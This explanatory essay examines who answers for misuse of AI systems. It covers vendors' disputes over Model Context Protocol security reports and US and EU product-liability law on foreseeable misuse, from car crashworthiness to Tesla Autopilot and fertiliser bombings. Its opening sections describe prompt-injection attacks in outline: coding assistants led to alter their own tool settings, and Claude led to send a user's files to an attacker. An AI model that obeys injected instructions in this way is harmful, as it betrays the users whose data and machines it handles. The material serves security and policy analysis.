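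The companies between Anthropic and the final user mostly gave the same answer as Anthropic. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, said the application's author must check untrusted input. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists more than a dozen products whose makers rejected its reports, saying that users were supposed to be able to run code, that developers further down the chain were responsible, or that the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but points out that attackers could still use the company's computers for free. Some application makers, including those of LiteLLM and DocsGPT, fixed their products.

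### Where the dispute stands now

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has kept the design and stated more clearly who must deal with the design's risks. The project's summary of its security policy says that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a tool with reduced privileges is responsible for isolating it. The project's current guidance, *Security Best Practices*, acknowledges that attackers can run any command through a local tool if the application lacks proper restrictions. It tells the makers of AI applications to get the user's consent and recommends that they use a sandbox.

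Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a major revision of the standard on 28 July 2026 also moved the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it. Kale, who builds AI agents for businesses, reports that the US National Security Agency warned in May that MCP's adoption had outpaced its security model. In September, OX found security shortcomings when it analyzed more than 15,000 MCP servers, Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

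The design could still change. According to the Model Context Protocol website, the project's security group has listed isolating STDIO programs among the topics for its working group on connections. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX contacted it, so Anthropic is no longer the only party to ask for a change. For now, a business that connects its chatbot to a tool through STDIO has to make sure strangers can't change the settings.

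### Does clicking "accept" count as consent?

OX Security found a related weakness in several AI coding assistants. A prompt injection could lead an assistant to change its own MCP settings. Windsurf made the change without asking, and this received a CVE entry. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot asked the user to approve something first. OX reports that, by their makers' standards, this meant there was no vulnerability. According to flyingpenguin, Cursor replied, "By design. User must click accept".

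Cursor has a point, because a coding assistant that could never change a file would be useless, and users have to make some decisions themselves. But OX says that a user could approve the change without knowing what was in it. The Model Context Protocol project sets a higher standard for applications that install local tools in one click, which must show the whole command, warn that it could be dangerous and get explicit approval. An assistant changing its own settings is a slightly different case, but the user needs the same information to make a real choice. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond correctly, and Cursor's answer similarly relies on users recognising a malicious change. A company could test whether they do by showing such changes to ordinary users and counting how many accept them.

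Other companies reject reports as outside their threat model. *The annoying part is not the bug*, an October 2026 post by an anonymous blogger (claudenews, 2026), criticises the software company Anomaly for doing this. An attacker controlling an outside MCP server could run code on a Windows user's machine when the user clicked to sign in, and Anomaly treated this as outside its product's security boundary. The blogger objects that the feature exists to connect to outside servers. The post is weak evidence about the details, but it identifies a real problem with such decisions. The flaw got no CVE entry, so businesses that scan their systems for known flaws would not find it.

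### A rejection that Anthropic reversed

Companies sometimes change their minds about whether an attack is in scope. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a prompt injection could make Claude send a user's private files to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Days later it told Rehberger that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

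The attack had not changed between the two decisions. The first decision treated it as a model following bad instructions, and the second as a theft of files, which nearly every company would accept as a security problem. Rehberger had publicised the case, and a researcher with a smaller audience might not have had the decision reconsidered. Letting researchers appeal to someone who did not make the first decision would be fairer than relying on publicity.

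### Legal protection for outside testers

A company may also ban the accounts of researchers who test its systems, for breaking its terms of use, or sue them for accessing the systems without permission. A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies' rules against misuse also discourage honest safety research, because some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They considered companies' own researcher access programmes inadequate because the companies choose who takes part. They proposed protecting researchers with a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans, and suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

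By 2025 this protection was still patchy. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the others. Overall, that is roughly 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, but adoption is voluntary.

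US law gives researchers only limited protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop a company from suing. The policy covers research into security flaws, so if a company says that a jailbreak is not a security flaw, a researcher who tests for jailbreaks can't be sure that the policy applies.

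Companies have good reasons to limit testing. OX ran its commands on live services with paying customers, and a less careful tester could have damaged those services or seen private data. A developer can't tell from its logs whether someone seeking help with a biological weapon is a researcher or an attacker, so a promise never to ban researchers would give attackers an excuse. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can respond may help more attackers than it stops. These risks justify requiring testers to use test accounts, protect other people's data and agree on a delay before publication, but they don't justify threatening someone who has followed those rules and reported a problem privately.

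A safe harbour usually covers only the testing that a policy allows, so a company that puts jailbreaks out of scope may withdraw legal protection along with the reward. It could still promise not to sue or ban anyone who follows its testing rules and privately reports a jailbreak, even if it pays nothing and doubts that it can fix the problem. Otherwise, its staff might learn about the jailbreak only after someone has used it.

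## When must a manufacturer answer for a user's misuse?

In the United States, responsibility for compensating the victim of a jailbreak falls mainly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them. Carmakers and other manufacturers have argued for decades that they shouldn't have to pay when customers misuse a product. Some courts once held that a manufacturer had to plan only for the use it intended, but most now ask which uses it could foresee.

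### Is a car meant to crash?

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side, which collapsed and killed him. The wagon's X-shaped frame had no steel rails along the sides. His widow argued that General Motors could foresee such collisions and should have protected the people inside. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected her claim by two votes to one. The majority held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if its maker can foresee them. They noted that General Motors could also foresee people driving into water, but nobody thought it had to fit its cars with pontoons. They added that legislatures could require cars to protect people in a crash if the public wanted that.

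Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and he thought General Motors owed its customers reasonable protection against foreseeable accidents that they could not avoid by driving carefully. He noted that the company's advertisement for the 1959 Oldsmobile had praised side rails as added protection.

Two years later another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took Kiley's side in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism into his head. General Motors again argued that it had no duty to design for collisions. The judges called this view of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". Using a car means driving on roads where crashes happen, and the judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some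 point in an accident that injured or killed someone. They said a manufacturer must take into account the environment in which people use its product.

General Motors made cars that were reasonably safe if nobody crashed, even though it knew that people would crash. A developer whose safety argument assumes honest users is doing much the same thing.

The Eighth Circuit limited the new duty. Manufacturers had to take reasonable care, given the technology of the time, but they did not have to build a car that was accident-proof or could float. General Motors would owe compensation only for the extra injury that the steering design had caused, not for the crash itself. The court decided only that Larsen was entitled to try to prove that the Corvair was badly designed, not that it was. General Motors said that safety standards should come from the federal vehicle safety law of 1966, but the judges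 pointed out that under that law, a company that met the standards could still be liable.

For some years courts disagreed about whether to follow Larsen or Evans. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* gives the example of Maryland, where a federal judge predicted in 1972 that the state would adopt the Larsen rule and a state appeals court then rejected it. But the Larsen rule eventually prevailed. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), about a truck driver who died of burns after his fuel tank ruptured in a crash, the Seventh Circuit called the rule it had adopted in Evans a "distinct minority" and overruled it.

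The change also helped people outside the vehicle. In 1963 a federal court in Texas had held that Chrysler had no duty to make a parked car safe for a child who rode a bicycle into its tail fins. Ten years later, the judges in *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc* cited *Larsen* when considering a bystander's injury from a parked Volkswagen bus. They thought the company could have foreseen that people would park its buses where children were playing.

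It is less clear how much the change helps the victims of a reckless driver. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the Seventh Circuit had held that General Motors did not have to hide a car's reserve power in its advertising to keep a "wantonly negligent driver" from misusing it. When the court overruled *Evans*, it also overruled *Schemel*, but only to the extent that *Schemel* rested on *Evans*. A court could still reach the same result today on other grounds, for instance by finding that the driver's recklessness was the only legal cause of the crash.

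### How much precaution does the law require?

Larsen sued General Motors for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A manufacturer can foresee both that cars will collide and that some will be driven into lakes, so foreseeability alone doesn't determine which of these it must design for. In a footnote, the Eighth Circuit quoted a legal scholar's answer, which was to weigh the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it.

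The American judge Learned Hand had expressed the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. A person is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

- B is the burden of the precaution, including its cost and any inconvenience.
- P is the probability of the harm.
- L is the loss if the harm happens.

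Few precautions work every time, so the burden should really be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

In an example with invented numbers, the developer of the shop's chatbot supplies many shops and could add an identity check that sends a code to the customer's phone. The check would cost $50,000 a year, including the value of honest customers' wasted time, and would stop 80% of impostors. Each leaked address causes an average loss of $20,000, because most victims suffer little but a few have to move house or are attacked.

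| | Impostors are rare | Impostors are common |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a year without the check | 1 | 10 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss the check would prevent | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost of the check | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Is it careless to leave the check out? | No | Yes |

The chatbot, the check and the harm to each victim are the same in both columns, which differ only in how often users misuse the chatbot. The answer changes once there are more than about three leaks a year. A developer that assumes honest users is therefore making a factual claim about how often misuse happens, and the assumption is reasonable only if that claim is roughly true.

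The law judges a developer by what it knew or should have known. If ten shops have complained about impostors, the developer can't rely on an old estimate of one leak a year, and it can't keep the estimate low by leaving complaints unread. The court in Larsen held that a manufacturer has a duty to inspect and test for designs that create an unreasonable risk.

Rare misuse can still justify an expensive precaution if the harm is large enough. A one in 100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster means an expected loss of $1 million a year, so a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth up to $500,000 a year. This is why a developer can't dismiss the risk of its model helping someone build biological weapons just because almost nobody asks for that help.

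Juries usually don't calculate the formula when they decide whether a company was reasonable, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. The formula still shows which facts the two sides should be arguing about.

### When is a design defective?

Where strict product liability applies, an injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The defect can be in how the company built a particular item, in the design of the whole product line, or in the warnings.

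States test designs in different ways. Florida's two tests appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), an order in a lawsuit over a Tesla crash:

- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
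- **Risk and utility.** A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

A reasonable alternative design should have been feasible when the company made the product, without costing too much or creating equal dangers of its own. A chatbot that never makes a mistake doesn't qualify because nobody can build one, but the phone code is a good candidate because many companies already use such codes.

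Both tests allow for foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't win just by showing that someone broke the rules. It can use misuse as a defence in several ways, though:

- It can argue that the use was too strange for any reasonable maker to plan for. If so, the product isn't defective and the maker owes nothing.
- It can argue that the user's conduct was the only legal cause of the harm. If so, it owes nothing even if the product had a defect.
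- It can argue that the user shares the blame. In many states it then pays only part of the compensation.

It is hard for a manufacturer to prove that a user's ordinary carelessness was the only cause of an injury, because the law in Florida, for example, allows an injury to have several legal causes. Deliberate crimes raise further questions about causation.

### When does a warning shift responsibility?

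A manufacturer may also reply that it warned users against what they did, and sometimes that is enough. Warnings work best for dangers that users wouldn't otherwise notice, the maker can't reasonably remove, and users can avoid once warned. A label saying not to mix two cleaning products is a good example. The Eighth Circuit observed that a maker should disclose hidden dangers but needn't warn about obvious ones, because everyone knows that knives cut.

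In Florida, a warning must make the possible harm apparent and be forceful enough that a reasonable person would take care, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. People who never read the warning usually can't challenge its wording, because better wording wouldn't have helped them. They can if the manufacturer is to blame for their not reading it, for example because it made the warning too hard to find.

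However, if a maker can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it should do so rather than issue a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, takes this position in its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability.

Suppose the chatbot in the invented example displays the notice "Enter only your own details", which costs $100 a year and deters 1% of impostors. When impostors are common, the notice prevents $2,000 of harm, so the developer should certainly display it. But about ten leaks a year remain, and the phone code would still prevent more than $158,000 of loss at a cost of $50,000, so the case for the code is almost unchanged. When impostors are rare, the code isn't worth its cost, and the notice may be all that reasonable care requires.

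A warning also does little to protect people who never see it. The customer whose address leaks may never have opened the chatbot, and the former partner with the parcel label can read the warning and ignore it.

Terms of use have the same weakness, because they are a contract with the user. If the user breaks them, the developer can close the account or perhaps sue, but the contract doesn't bind a stranger whom the user hurts. American courts generally refuse to enforce a disclaimer of liability for physical injury from a new consumer product, even against a buyer who agreed to it. A developer and a shop can agree which of them will pay a claim, but the victim can usually still sue either one.

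A specific warning to the shop can shift much more responsibility, because the shop can add a password before anyone gets hurt. A shop that ignores the warning would deserve much of the blame. But if the developer knows that most shops ignore it, that is foreseeable too, and the developer should consider refusing to connect the addresses until someone sets a password.

### The driver who dropped his phone

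The Florida lawsuit tested these rules on a product whose maker had clearly told users to pay attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but it needs an attentive driver. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 miles an hour, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 for that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood nearby. She died, and he was severely injured.

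McGee admitted that he had not been looking, that it was his job to watch the road, and that nothing had stopped him from preventing the crash. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a distracted driver. The victims' side had settled a separate lawsuit against McGee. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, no victim in earlier Autopilot lawsuits had been a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo were third parties who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot or agreed to any of its conditions.

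They had good evidence that Tesla could foresee inattention like McGee's. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes several parts of it:

- In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and carry on with Autopilot.
- The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car let him use it on a two-lane country road anyway.
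- After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply.
- In a survey of 675 drivers that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 thought the car could drive itself.

The limit on roads was a deployment assumption that Tesla had written down and could have enforced with software. The lockouts matter even more, because Tesla's system was recording that this driver repeatedly broke the condition.

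In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to dismiss the main claims before trial. She held that a jury could find that both McGee and Tesla had substantially contributed to the crash. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about distracted driving, since everyone knows it is dangerous. But Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly called cars on Autopilot safer than human drivers, and McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

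Bloom also had to decide which safety tests the jury could hear about. Tesla's expert had tested other companies' 2019 cars to show that none could have avoided the crash. She admitted the tests done at night and at high speed. She excluded daytime tests in which a car approached the back of another vehicle at 25 miles an hour, because they could not show whether a car would avoid hitting the side of a parked car at night at more than 60.

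In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School (2025) reported. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share of about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. These make up most of Tesla's total, which CarComplaints gives as $242,570,000 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

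Insurance Journal reported that Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict and that she refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict could still change.

### The case for Tesla

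The best argument against the verdict comes from business groups supporting Tesla, in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it. The victims' lawyers had proposed three alternative designs: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking automatically for hazards outside the lane. The groups respond that none of these was standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that no car on sale would have prevented the crash. They also fear that companies will stop offering new safety features if each one exposes them to lawsuits for not offering more.

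The argument is strongest for automatic braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake when it doesn't need to, and the car behind may hit it. An alternative design that prevents one kind of crash but causes another may not be reasonable.

The argument is much weaker when applied to blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable, and the victims' experts testified that General Motors restricted its own system in this way by 2019. The brief also says that McGee "overrode every safety feature", but before trial the two sides disagreed about which features still worked after he pressed the accelerator.

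Tesla has a stronger argument on causation. The victims' experts conceded that McGee could have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot. But the victims only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, for example because Autopilot had made McGee complacent. The jury accepted this, though another jury might reasonably have rejected it.

The punitive damages may be the easiest part of the verdict to attack. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's own share, the award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. That reduction would not change the jury's division of fault.

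### What changes in Europe

The European Union is replacing its 1985 product liability law with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly counts software as a product. The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. Injured people normally have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

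A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its beginning, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or children's behaviour, and warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. One dropped phone looks like a lapse of concentration, but a company might argue that 23 lockouts are unreasonable misuse.

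Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. If a crash like the one in Key Largo happened in Europe and a court found the car defective, McGee would be a third party in any claim by the two people by the Tahoe. The carmaker would owe them full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from McGee under national law. If McGee had been injured and sued, his inattention could reduce what he received. Tesla's share of the victims' losses in Florida was a third, whereas the European rule would have made it liable for all of them, although the directive provides only for compensation, not punitive damages.

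The recitals apply the third-party rule even when the third party exploits a security weakness, if that weakness made the product defective. Under Article 15, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so terms of use that ban attacks would not protect it from that person's claim.

The directive also covers assumptions that become false after release. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers could find it hard to argue that it was not responsible for a jailbreak discovered after release.

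The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally. A leaked address alone would not qualify, but an attack by someone who used it to find the victim could. A company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although some countries may limit this defence.

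The EU's AI Act instead sets rules that companies must follow before anyone gets hurt, and regulators can fine those that don't comply. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must estimate the risks of both intended use and such misuse. They must first remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks and give deployers the information and any training they need.

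The recruiter's CV-scoring tool from earlier would generally count as high-risk. Its instructions might tell recruiters to read every application and treat the score only as advice. But a busy recruiter will foreseeably reject everyone with a low score without reading their applications, so the provider has to consider that behaviour. It might make the tool show the evidence for each score before anyone can reject a candidate. Article 15 separately requires the tool to resist attacks, such as hidden text that a candidate adds to fool it.

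These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The shop's chatbot would probably not be high-risk.

The delay could also affect liability cases. Under the new directive, a court must presume a product defective if the injured person shows that it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. Until the AI Act's misuse duties apply, a victim can't use a breach of them to trigger the presumption and has to prove by other means that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

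## Does a criminal's act relieve the manufacturer of liability?

Unlike the careless driver in the Tesla case, a person who jailbreaks a model to plan an attack intends harm. American courts are more willing to excuse a manufacturer when a criminal comes between its product and the victim. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, likens the usual reaction to that of a person in the street, who might say that the mugger should be held responsible, not someone who was "merely" negligent.

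Robertson identifies two powerful defences in these cases, which typically work together. The defendant can argue that it had no duty to protect the victim from other people, and that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act that the law treats as relieving an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

### When a crime breaks the chain

A mugging in an apartment building may have several causes, including the mugger's decision and the landlord's failure to mend a lock. To win compensation, the victim has to show that the defendant's conduct was a "proximate cause", meaning one connected closely enough with the harm to justify liability. Courts in Oklahoma, which call a superseding cause a "supervening" one, use a three-part test that Judge Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, sets out. A later act relieves the defendant only if it was:

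- independent of what the defendant did;
- enough by itself to bring about the harm;
- not reasonably foreseeable.

The second part is easier to meet than it sounds, because an act can count as "enough by itself" even if the defendant's product made it possible. Much of the argument is therefore about what the defendant could foresee.

Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier summary by the American Law Institute, covers defendants who were negligent partly or wholly because someone else was likely to act in a certain way. They are not excused when that person does so, even if the act is a crime. *Johnston v. Harris*, a 1972 Michigan case, quotes this rule. In that case, a robber attacked a tenant in the unlocked, poorly lit entrance of an apartment building. Landlords fit locks and lights partly because of robbers, so a landlord who carelessly leaves them out can't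 escape liability by blaming the robber. An older wording of the rule, which the Supreme Court of California quotes, uses the phrase "realizable likelihood", which suggests that never having thought about the danger is no excuse.

The same reasoning would apply to the shop's chatbot. If leaving out the identity check was careless, that was because of the risk of impostors, so an impostor's crime can't excuse the developer.

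But section 449 helps only a victim who can show that the defendant was negligent. Under another part of the *Restatement*, people can ordinarily assume that nobody will break the criminal law. Manufacturers therefore try to win earlier, by arguing that they had no duty to guard against the crime. A judge decides whether a duty exists, so a company that wins on that question avoids a jury, which would usually decide whether the crime was foreseeable.

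### Why the fertiliser makers won

On 26 February 1993 terrorists exploded a bomb in a garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued three companies over the ammonium nitrate and urea in the bomb. Both came as small fertiliser pellets that were not explosive until the bombers mixed them with other chemicals.

The Port Authority said the companies could have made the pellets much harder to detonate. An inventor had patented an inexpensive additive for ammonium nitrate in 1968, and from 1985 anyone could use the invention without paying a licence fee. After anti-war protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building, several states considered requiring such an additive, but fertiliser manufacturers resisted and the bills failed. Several European countries had restricted these fertilisers by the mid-1970s. The companies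 asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges had to assume all of this was true.

The companies still won. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, Judge Roth (1999), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that they had no duty to the Port Authority under New Jersey or New York law. The maker of a raw material that isn't dangerous in itself doesn't have to stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous. A manufacturer also doesn't have to prevent a criminal misuse that is entirely foreign to the product's purpose. Roth added that the companies had no control over the fertiliser after selling it, and that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause in any case.

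New Jersey holds manufacturers liable for some misuse and alteration, but only if it was "objectively" foreseeable. That depends on the industry's general experience, not on what one company knew. Roth agreed with the trial judge that one accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks around the world made such a bombing only "a remote or theoretical possibility".

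This is the least convincing part of the decision. If governments on two continents had considered or adopted rules against fertiliser bombs, and the industry had followed the debate, the danger seems to have been part of the industry's general experience. A jury might still have sided with the companies, but it is hard to see why no reasonable jury could have found against them.

Under New York law, foreseeability mattered less. Roth cited a decision that a manufacturer was not liable after someone removed a machine's safety guards, however foreseeable the removal was. In another case, the maker of Tylenol was not liable after a criminal put cyanide in its capsules, even though the same thing had happened four years earlier and solid caplets would have been harder to poison. Roth also rejected the claim that the fertiliser makers should have warned shops to check why customers wanted the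 product, partly because such determined terrorists might have got it anyway.

The other fertiliser case followed the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertiliser through a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. They also alleged that a speaker at an industry meeting in the early 1970s had pointed out that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load into a town.

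Judge Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen terrorists trying to make such a bomb somewhere in the United States, but held that this was not foreseeable enough. The usual buyer at a farm cooperative is a farmer, and ICI had no reason to suspect these customers. Russell also counted the alleged mislabelling in ICI's favour, because a company has less reason to expect bombers among people buying fertiliser than among people buying explosives. That reasoning seems backwards, since the victims were complaining that the label had put a bomb-making material on open sale.

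The victims relied on section 449, but it didn't help them because Russell found that ICI had no duty to prevent the crime. In Oklahoma, nobody has to prevent other people's crimes unless they have a special relationship with the victim, such as a landlord's with a tenant, or their own act exposes the victim to a "recognizable high degree of risk" from criminals. Russell found that neither exception applied. In 1998 the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal, holding that the bombing was a supervening cause, in a passage that Roth quotes with approval.

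William Hoeveler, a judge in the World Trade Center case, doubted that these results would last. In a short concurring opinion, he agreed with Roth but wrote that both decisions rested "largely on a slender and temporal reed: lack of foreseeability". He thought that experience, together with manufacturers' failure to use available safeguards, might in time create new duties.

### Why Boeing couldn't end its case early

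Boeing raised the same defences in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. People injured at the Pentagon and relatives of people killed in two of the four crashes alleged that flimsy cockpit doors on Boeing's 757s had let the hijackers take control. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss most of these claims.

Boeing argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks. Hellerstein replied that terrorists had often hijacked planes and had often killed themselves to kill others, even if they had never before combined the two. Under Virginia law, which governed the Pentagon claims, Boeing didn't need to foresee exactly how people would be hurt, only that "some injury" would probably result from a badly designed door.

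Boeing also argued that the hijackers were not the door's intended users. Hellerstein said the intended users were the pilots and passengers, who needed the door to stay shut. If the person who breaks through a door counted as its user, no maker of doors or locks could be liable.

Boeing's third argument was that the Federal Aviation Administration had not required impenetrable cockpit doors. The agency explained in 2002 that the doors had been mainly meant to give pilots privacy. Judge Hellerstein thought that the agency's standards might carry some weight, but that its later description of them did not settle the full extent of a manufacturer's duty.

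Boeing then cited the fertiliser cases, along with two others in which a court had found a third party's act unforeseeable. In one, a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch and derailed part of a freight train. Nobody had tampered with that switch before, and the railway had used the type for more than 40 years. In the other, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean passenger plane in 1983 after it had strayed off course, allegedly because of a fault in Boeing's navigation system. Hellerstein distinguished all these cases because an intruder crashing the plane was "the very risk that Boeing should reasonably have foreseen", which is essentially the reasoning of section 449.

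He also let people on the ground sue the airlines and their security companies. In allowing those claims, he stressed that the airlines controlled who boarded a plane and what they carried, whereas fertiliser makers couldn't choose who bought their products. But once Boeing had delivered an aircraft, it had no more control over who entered the cockpit than ICI had over who bought fertiliser in Kansas. So a manufacturer can owe a duty without controlling its product after sale, at least if the product is partly meant to keep intruders out.

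Hellerstein did not find Boeing liable. He assumed that the families' allegations were true, as Roth and Russell had done with the fertiliser claims, and he had seen no evidence yet. He said Boeing might still prove that its doors were not unreasonably dangerous. He also dismissed the strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash, because Virginia doesn't allow such claims against manufacturers.

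### Guns, where Congress stepped in

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to victims who accused them of careless marketing and distribution. It did so even though shootings are far more predictable than fertiliser bombs, and a criminal doesn't have to alter a gun to kill someone with it. If foreseeability and alteration were all that mattered, gun makers would be more likely than ICI to be held liable.

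The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York summarises *Hamilton* as finding the connection between manufacturer and victim too remote. A gun passed from the manufacturer to a distributor, a shop and a lawful buyer before an unlawful owner used it to harm someone. The judges feared that holding manufacturers liable would let an indeterminate group of people sue an indeterminate group of companies, without doing much to control illegal guns. They said that a duty to restrain other people usually arises where the defendant is in the best position to prevent the harm.

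This limit came from the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. In 2005 Congress added a statutory limit, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. One of its exceptions allows suits over some design defects, but if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, that exception treats the shooter's act as the only proximate cause. The crime is therefore a superseding cause under that exception, even if it was foreseeable.

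Another exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby cause the harm. Mexico relied on it in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), alleging that American manufacturers had helped dealers sell guns illegally to people who supplied drug cartels. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some dealers broke the law and continuing to supply the market without tighter controls did not amount to aiding and abetting their crimes. The Court didn't decide whether the manufacturers had proximately caused Mexico's losses, or what ordinary negligence law would have required of them.

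The statute covers firearms and ammunition, so an AI developer can't use it. The developer could cite *Hamilton*, but courts can adapt a common-law rule to a new product more easily than a statute. Statutes can also limit damages while leaving the duty in place. After the September 11 attacks, for example, Congress capped the liability of the airlines, Boeing and others at the amount of their insurance.

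### What moved the courts

| Consideration | Fertiliser | Cockpit doors | Guns in *Hamilton* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier similar crimes | Some bombings, mostly abroad or decades old | Many hijackings and suicide attacks, never combined | Very many |
| Harm the maker had to foresee | Something close to the actual bombing | Some injury from an intruder in the cockpit | Foreseeability did not decide the case |
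| Alteration of the product | Bombers mixed in other chemicals | None alleged | None needed |
| Safer design | A cheap additive, allegedly | A stronger door, allegedly | The claim was about marketing and distribution |
| Control after sale | None | None for Boeing, much for the airlines | Little, through a long chain of sellers |
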